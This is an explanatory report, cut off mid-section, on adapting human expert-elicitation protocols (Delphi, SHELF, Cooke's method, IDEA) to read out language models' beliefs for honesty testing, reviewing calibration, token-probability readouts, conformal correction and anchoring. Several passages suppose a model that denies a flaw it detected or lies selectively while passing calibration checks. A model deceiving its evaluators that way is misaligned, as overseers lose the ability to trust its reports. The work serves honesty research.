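# Using structured elicitation protocols to measure what language models believe

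## How does structured elicitation work with people, and what could it measure in a model?

Structured elicitation is a set of methods for drawing probability judgements from people who know a subject, under conditions that keep those judgements as careful and honest as possible. Ecologists, engineers and health economists use it when a decision depends on a number nobody has been able to measure, such as how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 or how long patients will survive on a new treatment. An elicitation protocol fixes each step, from the wording of the question to the arithmetic that combines several experts' answers. The result is a probability, or a probability distribution over the possible values of the quantity. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. Elicitation protocols were designed for people, but they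 may also help researchers find out what these models believe.

Testing a model's honesty requires measuring its beliefs separately from its statements, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether the software it has just written has a security flaw. The model answers that there is almost certainly none, but the engineer later finds one. The model may have overlooked the flaw, or it may have detected the flaw and denied it, and the engineer cannot tell which from the answer alone.

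Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is saying what is true. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle is honest but inaccurate, while a misinformed liar can say something true by accident. A belief report is an answer that an evaluator treats as evidence of what the respondent holds to be true. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, which should be 80% for a set of 80% intervals.

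Good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated while withholding everything she knows about each particular day.

### Four protocols for human experts

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi, the oldest protocol in common use, in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary that includes the arguments behind the outlying answers. The experts then revise their answers in private, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. A typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Users of Delphi have defined consensus as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement, according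 to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). A later variant from the European Food Safety Authority doesn't require consensus. Experts give distributions instead of single numbers, and the analyst averages them after a fixed number of rounds.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings experts together in one room. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a one-day workshop held in July 2014 as part of a project for the UK Department of Health. Five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of relevant evidence. The dossier is meant to keep people from relying on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, which tends to be recent or their own. The group then agreed on an exact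 definition of the quantity.

After that, each expert worked alone. In SHELF, an expert first writes a lower and an upper bound, placed so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator tests the bounds by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. If the expert's reaction is anything other than "that must be an error", the range is too narrow. The expert then gives the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and the quartiles, which together with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. Software fits a probability distribution to these numbers. The experts then see one another's answers for the first time and debate them, while the facilitator encourages quiet experts to speak and keeps loud ones from dominating. Finally, they settle on a single distribution. Where they still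 disagree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would summarize their views.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method (also known as the Classical Model) that involves no negotiation. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with calibration questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For example, a panel on food-borne disease was asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) The expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. The analyst then computes two scores.

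The score for statistical accuracy is a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a mismatch at least this bad if the expert's stated probabilities were right. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true answers fall in the four ranges 0, 5, 4 and 1 times. The statistic is about 1.5 and the score is 0.68, which is good. For another expert the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside the expert's 90% intervals. The statistic is 15 and the score is about 0.002.

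The other score, for information, rises as the expert's distributions become more concentrated. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and in the usual version anyone below a threshold of statistical accuracy gets no weight. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) borrows from Delphi and Cooke. Experts investigate the question and make a private estimate, look at everyone's anonymous answers, discuss them, and make a second private estimate. The analyst then averages the second estimates. For quantities, each estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. Experts choose their own confidence level because earlier work found they were less overconfident when they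 did. Since these levels differ, the analyst has to widen or narrow the intervals to a common level before comparing them.

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 30, a highest of 60 and a best guess of 40, with 60% confidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, rescale such intervals to 80% by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each bound by the ratio of the two levels, here 80/60:

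- lower bound: 40 − (40 − 30) × 80/60 = 26.7
- upper bound: 40 + (60 − 40) × 80/60 = 66.7

Linear rescaling is a convenience. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on either side of 40, the right multiplier would be about 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the interval would run from 24.8 to 70.5. Hemming and colleagues found that the choice of rescaling method made little difference to the discussion that followed. They also told participants to correct the rescaled interval in the second round if it did not match their beliefs.

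### How much the protocols help

People need help expressing their uncertainty accurately. O'Hagan notes that in some experiments as few as 65% of subjects' 95% intervals contained the true value. Experts often do poorly too. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions, and about three-quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

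Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, to estimate future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish and the number of hot days. Participants could revise their estimates in a second round, after feedback and discussion. Fifty-eight people took part in both rounds, and 13 questions could be scored. The median coverage of the groups' 80% intervals rose from 69% to 77%, and of the 44 people who changed any best guess, 36 became more accurate. Some of the largest gains came from correcting misreadings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, apparently confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and lowered the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. The trial had no control group, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that people might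 have improved just as much if they had simply been asked to think again.

Cooke's weighting has more data behind it. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions of interest, so they usually test the weighting by computing weights from 80% of the calibration questions and scoring the result on the rest. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights beat equal weights on this test in 42 of the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017) had earlier found the same in 26 of 33 studies, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, but most of those studies are also in the larger set, so the two counts are not independent. The gain came from sharpness, as the performance-weighted distributions were markedly narrower than the equally weighted ones but scored somewhat worse on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54.

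Asking experts for full distributions helps even when only a single best number is needed. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a performance-weighted combination. For the ground-beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200.

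They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. If they were, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should produce panels much like the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. By chance, this would happen in only two or three studies. So some experts do seem to be consistently better than others at judging uncertainty, at least within one set of questions.

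Nobody can say which protocol is best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method. O'Hagan explains that such an experiment would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, and questions whose answers later became known. A bigger problem for a test of honesty is that all these figures compare experts' answers with the truth, not with what the experts believed. Unlike the number of starfish, those beliefs can't be checked in a later survey.

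### Distortions and the safeguards against them

Much of the detail in these protocols is meant to prevent specific errors. The best known is anchoring, in which a number that people see before answering pulls their estimate towards it. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions.

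A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by a change in wording when the facts and the question stay the same. Dividing the possibilities into different categories can cause one. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, some participants gave the category "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077. Others saw the same range split into two categories, and their probabilities for the two added up to 0.104. The sample was small, but the result fits a well-known experiment on why a car fails to start.

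People may be overconfident partly because "very likely" is vague. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, participants estimated how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a time they were 95% sure the ride would not exceed or one they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. This is why SHELF relies on quartiles to describe uncertainty and uses the outer bounds mainly to get people to consider a wide range of values.

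| Distortion | What it does to an answer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number seen beforehand drags the estimate towards it | The facilitator supplies no figures; the expert gives both bounds before the best guess |
| Framing | Wording or categories shift the answer although the facts have not changed | An exact definition that every expert accepts; discussion to bring out different readings |
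| Group pressure | Experts move towards the senior, the loud or the majority | Private first estimates; anonymous feedback; a second private estimate and a mathematical average in place of a negotiated one |
| Overconfidence | Intervals come out too narrow | Bounds first, with a challenge to them; a confidence level of the expert's own choosing; calibration questions |
| Dishonesty | The expert reports something other than the belief | A record of conflicts of interest; written reasons; scores that favour true beliefs |

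The protocols differ most in how they handle group pressure. IDEA is meant to keep the discussion and remove the pressure. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which applied IDEA to military technology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. SHELF's designers accept some risk of pressure so that experts can have a real argument, and rely on a skilled facilitator to limit it. Delphi's anonymity hides who holds a view but not how many hold it, so an expert who reads that most of the panel chose a lower figure may lower their own without having learned anything.

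These protocols offer little protection against dishonesty. A proper scoring rule scores probability reports so that respondents can expect the highest score by reporting their true beliefs. Colson and Cooke state that Cooke's combined score has this property in the long run. Nobody had checked whether IDEA's scoring does, and Hemming and colleagues hoped it would be enough to tell participants that they would be scored on accuracy, coverage and the width of their intervals. Soares and colleagues warn of motivational biases, where an expert with a stake in the outcome overrates the chance of the result they want, but such a person may well be sincere. They also find that all five protocols they reviewed offer little guidance on how to motivate experts. On the whole, the designers of these procedures assumed a respondent who is willing to help but bad at probability, and an evaluator who suspects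 a model of lying cannot assume that willingness.

### What changes when the respondent is a model

In some respects a model is an easier subject than a person, because a human expert can normally give an evaluator only a stated figure. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Software usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats. An evaluator who wants a model's probability for rain tomorrow can therefore ask it for a figure, read off the probability of the token "yes", or ask the question a hundred times and count how often it answers yes.

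Token probabilities need careful interpretation because they are in the first place probabilities about text. A model may put 0.9 on "yes" partly because "yes" is the usual reply to questions phrased that way. In post-training, the training that follows initial text prediction and makes a model follow instructions and act as an assistant, developers also reward some kinds of answer and discourage others. A hedge or a confident tone may therefore be a habit from post-training that has little to do with how likely the model takes the claim to be.

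The greatest advantage of questioning a model rather than a person is that its memory of earlier questions can be cleared. O'Hagan needed two sets of 90 people for his census experiment because anyone who had seen the figure of 8 million could not then answer as if they hadn't. With a model, the evaluator can try both orders on a single respondent by using a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones. Lorenz and Fritz make this a setting in their procedure. The analyst keeps the conversation history between questions when related answers should be consistent, and clears it when each answer should be independent of the last.

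A model can also be questioned repeatedly and easily, without fatigue from one run affecting the next. But a thousand runs are still a thousand answers from one respondent. They show how stable the answer is, and if the model picked up a false belief in training, they will repeat it. Agreement between runs is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between experts who trained in different places. Whether a panel of models does any better is a separate question. The protocols do not strictly need a panel. According to the SHELF website, a facilitator can use the framework with one expert after only trivial changes.

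Incentives carry over badly from people to models. A human expert may want the fee or a reputation for good judgement, but a model has no evident stake in a payment. As far as anyone can tell from outside, a promise of money in the prompt is just more text for it to respond to. Whether scoring rules can work on models at all is a question for later.

Cooke's calibration questions run into two difficulties. A model may have read the answers during training. Lorenz and Fritz partly addressed this by using three test sets, two of which came out after their two leading models' training data ended. The more serious difficulty is that Cooke's method assumes performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. That assumption is plausible for skill, and the shuffling test lends it some support, but it is not plausible for honesty. A respondent with something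 to hide can answer truthfully about rainfall and salmonella and lie only about what it wants to hide, and a perfect record on the calibration questions would then make the lie more convincing.

### Good estimates and true beliefs

People may elicit probabilities from a model for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. They may want a good estimate of something in the world, using the model as a cheap substitute for an expert, or they may want to know what the model believes, whether or not it is right.

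Most work that applies these protocols to models uses them to estimate facts about the world. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate the harm that AI-assisted crime could do. They try out models as estimators because few people are expert in both AI and the particular risk, but require a check against human experts first. Lorenz and Fritz had models predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For their two leading models, the correlations between predicted and real success rates were between 0.91 and 0.98. This is a strong result for anyone who needs the estimates, but it doesn't show that the models have beliefs or that their beliefs match what they wrote, because the only test was agreement with the facts.

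In the human literature, Soares and colleagues hold that elicitation should describe the expert's beliefs, which no one can observe directly. Yet most protocols end by merging several experts' judgments into one distribution, and O'Hagan asks whose distribution that is. A mathematical average is not the belief of anyone on the panel, and even a negotiated consensus may be a compromise that no member holds. The merged distribution is still useful to a decision-maker because it tends to be better than the individual ones. But an evaluator can't use it to catch a lie, because that requires comparing what one speaker says with what that same speaker believes.

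The aims also call for different handling of the same answer. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each claim in a class, but only 70% of the claims turn out to be true. To get good estimates, a user should read the model's 90% on such claims as 70%. This correction would be a mistake when measuring belief, because it would replace an overconfident but honestly reported belief with a number the model never held. An evidence dossier raises a similar problem. It improves the estimate, but after reading it the model may sincerely hold a view that it did not hold when it made the statement under suspicion. If the engineer with the faulty software gives the model a report on the flaw and then asks again, she cannot tell from a truthful "yes, there is a flaw" whether the first answer was a lie.

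## How can a probability distribution be read out of a language model?

An evaluator can obtain a model's probability for a claim in several ways, called readouts, such as asking the model for a number or reading its token probabilities. Readouts often disagree about the same question, sometimes by a lot. When they do, either the model has no single degree of belief in the claim or at least one readout doesn't measure it.

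### One question, five readouts

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans in 2017–2018 who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. An evaluator could use any of the main readouts with the smoking question. The answers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely a claim is to be true, for example that more than 40% had smoked that many. The model replies "70%". This works even when the developer hides the token probabilities, but the replies are coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that on a broad exam-style test, GPT-5.2's most common confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 95, and its three most common values made up 83% of its answers. Phrases such as "very likely" add another problem, since *How Unlikely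 Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that models read the same phrase as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they believe.

The evaluator can also ask for a best estimate with a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a given probability. The model might reply 41%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 44%. Other versions ask for several quantiles, or for the type and parameters of a distribution. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this interval implies a probability of about 74% that the true figure is above 40%, which does not quite match the 70% it stated. (Whether a model's probabilities fit together is a test in its own right.)

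The evaluator can use token probabilities by asking the model whether a claim is true or false and looking at the tokens that could begin its reply. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.46, "False" has 0.04, and the rest goes to other openings such as "Based on". Dividing 0.46 by the combined probability of the two words, 0.50, gives the claim a probability of 92%. For an answer several tokens long, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) does this for correlation coefficients, following the likely sequences of digits in GPT-4o's reply to build a distribution over the values it might have given.

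Counting answers over repeated samples needs no access to token probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities and draws a token. At temperature 1, about 92 of every 100 true-or-false replies would be "True", and counting gives the same result as reading the token probabilities, apart from sampling noise. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proves this equivalence for choices among fixed options. At temperature 0.2, odds of 11.5 to 1 become about 200,000 to 1, so all hundred replies will almost certainly be "True". *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model reasons before answering, it may already have settled on an answer in its written reasoning, so the token probabilities that follow describe only that one run.

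Iterated in-context learning recovers a whole distribution from a model's single predictions, without asking it to state the distribution. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted the method from experiments on people. In one task, they told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it predicted 78, their program drew a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again. They repeated this process in 100 separate chains of 12 rounds each and treated the final predictions as a sample from GPT-4's prior, the distribution of lifespans it assumes before learning anything about the man.

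The method works if each prediction is a random draw from the posterior distribution p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h)p(h), where h is the lifespan, d is the age and p(h) is the prior. If the lifespans in one round follow the prior and an age is drawn from p(d|h) for each, the pairs of lifespan and age follow the joint distribution p(d|h)p(h). Drawing a new lifespan from the posterior for each age leaves that joint distribution unchanged, so the next round's lifespans also follow the prior. If the starting lifespans don't follow the prior, their distribution moves towards it over later rounds.

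| Readout | What the evaluator supplies | What comes back | Smoking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | A claim | One number | 70% |
| Stated interval | A question and a confidence level | A best estimate and two bounds | 41%, from 38% to 44% |
| Token probabilities | A claim to judge true or false | The probabilities of "True" and "False" | 92% |
| Repeated samples | The same claim many times, at a set temperature | A count of each answer | 92 or 100 out of 100 |
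| Iterated in-context learning | A chain of prompts, each built from the last answer | A sample from the model's prior | A spread of percentages |

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method depends on GPT-4 behaving roughly like this ideal reasoner. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines what happens when a model gives a fixed best answer instead of a random draw. This matters for one of Zhu and Griffiths's own tasks, in which they showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked for the coin's chance of heads, and generated the next ten flips from its answer. Most chains ended near 0 or 1, which would be an odd belief about coins, though experiments on people have produced a similar pattern. But a model that merely repeated the share of heads it had just seen would produce much the same result, because a chain that reached ten heads or ten tails would stay there.

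The recovered priors had some predictive value. In a task about whether a protein switches a gene on, a Bayesian calculation using the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's other judgments, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. When the protein switched the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The method may appeal more to someone evaluating honesty, because the model never states the recovered distribution. GPT-4 tended to refuse direct questions about the future, but the chains produced a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

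### Where the readouts disagree

Some of the largest differences between methods are between having a model write out a distribution and sampling its answers repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose destinations for flights leaving Indianapolis. The model named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate calls at temperature 0.2, but when it wrote out a whole distribution in one call, it included 34 or 35 airports.

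*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures this gap as a distance from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Models were off by 0.03 on average when they described five target distributions in a single call. When they produced one draw per call, they were off by 0.43 to 0.52, even if the prompt named the bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

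A person can show the same gap without being dishonest. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 60% chance may answer "yes" every time she is asked whether it will rain, and a hundred identical answers would not reveal whether her probability was 60% or 99%. In models, post-training seems to make the problem worse. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which the collapse onto one answer grew at every stage of post-training. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that models asked for a random digit had token probabilities much closer to uniform before post-training than after it. On *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark on predicting how groups of people answer questions, token probabilities worked reasonably well for models without post-training and often failed for the others. So an evaluator who samples a chat model, or reads its token probabilities, may partly be measuring a trained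 tendency to settle on one answer.

Token probabilities can still do better than stated numbers. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). GPT-4o-mini's stated 95% intervals contained the truth 59% of the time, while intervals built from its token probabilities did so 89% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed the stated intervals, which contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. On a score that penalizes both width and misses, the token-probability intervals did better at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at 90%.

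Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, had models estimate the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another. The probabilities the models stated were closer to the published values than a uniform guess, but the probabilities they assigned to answer tokens such as "True" were less accurate than random numbers.

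Early studies also disagreed. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers were true or false, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues found stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Other comparisons favoured token probabilities. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on multiple-choice questions that also favoured them.

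This is partly because a token probability depends on all the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five models on four sets of questions, keeping each model's answer fixed and computing its token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. This change alone reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral.

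Stated confidence also has weaknesses. Kim and Kang asked models to rate their confidence in supplied answers. On one set of trivia questions, the models gave a correct answer in its standard spelling 0.114 more confidence than a correct answer under another accepted name. Across their data, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones.

Numerical predictions also depend on whether the model answers several questions separately or together. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. When models wrote all the heights in one reply, each number depended on the ones before it. The resulting curves were more coherent, but they fitted the given points less well and changed less when the prompt warned that many curves could fit the data. Separate questions brought out more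 of the uncertainty. In a joint reply, the two usual measures of uncertainty could also disagree. A model might assign a high probability to each number because the earlier ones had committed it to a curve, yet produce a different curve on the next run. Lei and Cooper use "belief" only for the predictions that a particular prompt and procedure bring out, and make no claim about the model's internal state.

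If a model states 70% while its token probabilities imply 92%, the gap is weak evidence that the model is lying, because it may only reflect a difference between the two measurements. An evaluator would learn more by using a single readout, with the prompt and temperature held fixed, and comparing the model's answers when it has a reason to mislead with its answers when it has none.

### How stated distributions compare with the facts

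Hobor and colleagues used 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets covering personality, health and jobs. They computed the answers from raw data so that models could not simply recall published figures. Nine of the eleven models can reason at length before answering, and Hobor and colleagues ran these at low, medium and high effort where the model supported it. Each reply had to contain an estimate and a 95% interval.

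Those intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Even the poor human results that O'Hagan cites reached 65%. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, and its intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 90% and 9.5%. The models all date from 2025, and later ones may be better calibrated.

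Across all the reasoning models, extra reasoning widened the intervals but did not significantly change accuracy or coverage, although GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort. Missing answers complicate the comparison because DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort left 89% of the questions unanswered when it used up its allowance, and the ones it did answer tended to be easier.

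The intervals were too narrow. On percentage questions from a US health survey, many were also in the wrong place, since the median estimate was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%. Neither fault shows that a model misreported its belief, because a model that believed its narrow range would get the same coverage as one that was unsure but reported the same range.

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) compares models' estimates with small samples of real data. The model reasons about a quantity and then states a distribution for it. The benchmark has 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance. Most describe randomly chosen subgroups, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Across the models tested, the stated distributions were about as accurate as estimates from five random observations. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer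 to the truth than a five-observation estimate on 74% of the health questions but only 37% of the job questions. It came closer than a 30-observation estimate on 38% and 9%, respectively. Combining the model's distribution with the observations usually worked better than using the observations alone, so the distributions contained useful information.

Renda and colleagues asked for the parameters of a distribution, for five quantiles, or for a mean and a standard deviation, and found no important change in accuracy or calibration. Their results are therefore less likely to come from one awkward format. But in all three formats the model states its distribution in its answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether token probabilities would agree with these stated answers.

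Their prompts also told the model to express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. Gong and Castro Fernandez found that models can confuse different kinds of uncertainty. When they asked GPT-4o for a mean and standard deviation for each of 2,096 correlations, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of them. It was apparently reporting the sampling error of an imagined study with 100 cases, rather than its own uncertainty about each correlation, which would depend on what it knew about the variables.

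### Correcting intervals against the truth

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adjusts intervals until they reach the intended coverage. Hobor and colleagues applied it separately to each combination of model, effort level and dataset. They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration and gave each one a score, which was the distance between the estimate and the truth divided by the width of the stated interval. For an estimate of 41%, an interval from 38% to 44% and a true value of 47%, the score was 6/6, or 1.

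With n calibration questions, the analyst sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets q to the score at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. For each new question, the corrected interval extends q times the original interval's width on either side of the estimate. If q is 3, the interval from 38% to 44% becomes 23% to 59%.

This works because, if the new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 30 calibration questions, the rule picks the largest of their scores, and the new score has a 30 in 31 chance of being no larger. One bad miss on a calibration question can therefore set the width of every later interval.

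The correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations, with q typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as expanding the intervals two to five times, but their formula adds q widths on each side, so the corrected intervals are four to ten times as wide as the stated ones.

This correction, like reading a model's 90% as 70%, makes the model's answers more reliable but does not show what the model believed. Suppose one model believes that the figure lies between 38% and 44%, while another considers anything from 20% to 60% plausible but reports the same narrow range. If the two models give the same answers to every question, the method produces the same corrected intervals for both. As Epstein and colleagues note, the coverage guarantee holds regardless of how the original intervals were produced. The guarantee is also an average over the pool of questions,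 so it protects against selective lying no better than Cooke's calibration questions do.

Other kinds of tuning against known answers have the same limitation. In Gong and Castro Fernandez's study, 95% intervals from the distributions GPT-4o stated contained the true correlation 49.1% of the time, and those from its token probabilities did so 59.9% of the time. The second figure rose to 89.2% after the researchers used 300 known correlations to choose how much to smooth the distributions. Most of the width of the final distributions came from that choice rather than from GPT-4o.

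Epstein and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require knowing the true answers. They suggest that a model has a full distribution but considers only a random slice of it each time it answers, and gives bounds for that slice. This would explain why coverage stops rising when they ask for more certainty. To estimate the full distribution's limits, an analyst can ask for a 95% interval many times, then take the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds. With enough repetitions, these percentiles should in principle approach those limits, but only if the hypothesis is true and the model answers honestly each time.

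### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can also bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied ten fairly small models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gave to the correct option. The models had to predict this probability before answering each question. Before training, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

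Yax and colleagues note that both the training and the readout changed between these measurements. The untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the trained models' confidence came from a probe, a small formula that turns a model's internal activations into a number. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new readout.

They also measured how closely the trained confidence correlated with accuracy and with output consistency. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option, correct or not, and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. On arithmetic questions close to the training data, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics further from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. There the model was often highly confident on questions where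 it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

The ability to track consistency probably draws on something the model already had, because it appeared early in training and carried over to unrelated subjects. Other research suggests that models hold more information about their confidence than they state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence merely repeats the token probabilities or involves a separate evaluation of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models do evaluate the answer separately, and that they do so while answering, before anyone asks them to. Probes of internal activations could partly separate right answers from wrong ones on questions where stated confidence was almost useless.

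Learning to track accuracy looks more like learning to make a new report. This ability developed later and worked only on questions similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare it to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one diagnosis but, after training, reports 30% confidence because its answers to such questions are usually wrong. The 30% may be a better guide for a doctor, but it relies on information from the answer key, as a conformal correction does, and does not show how sure the model was before the training.

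This experiment offers little support for the idea that training could sincerely change a model's confidence, as learning that she is often wrong about medicine can change a person's. The training left the models unable to answer the questions, and their confidence applied to the answers of the untrained versions. The consistency signal does not prove sincerity either, since a model that deliberately gave the same false answer every time would also score close to 1.

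## How far does a number in the prompt pull a model's estimate?

Adding a single number to a prompt can be enough to change a model's answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

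Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman turned the effect into a measurement in 1995. Their anchoring index is the shift in estimates divided by the distance between the anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that values for people are usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. If anchors of 0 and 100 had produced the same two medians, the index would have been 0.20, so comparisons between studies with different anchors are rough.

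A logarithmic version of the index makes more sense for quantities that, unlike percentages, have no upper limit. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) replaces each estimate and anchor with its natural logarithm before doing the same division. Suppose anchors of 100 and 10,000 lead to estimates of 500 and 2,000. The ordinary index is 1,500/9,900, or 0.15. The logarithmic index is ln 4/ln 100, or 0.30, because the estimates differ by a factor of 4 and the anchors by a factor of 100.

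### Measurements on models

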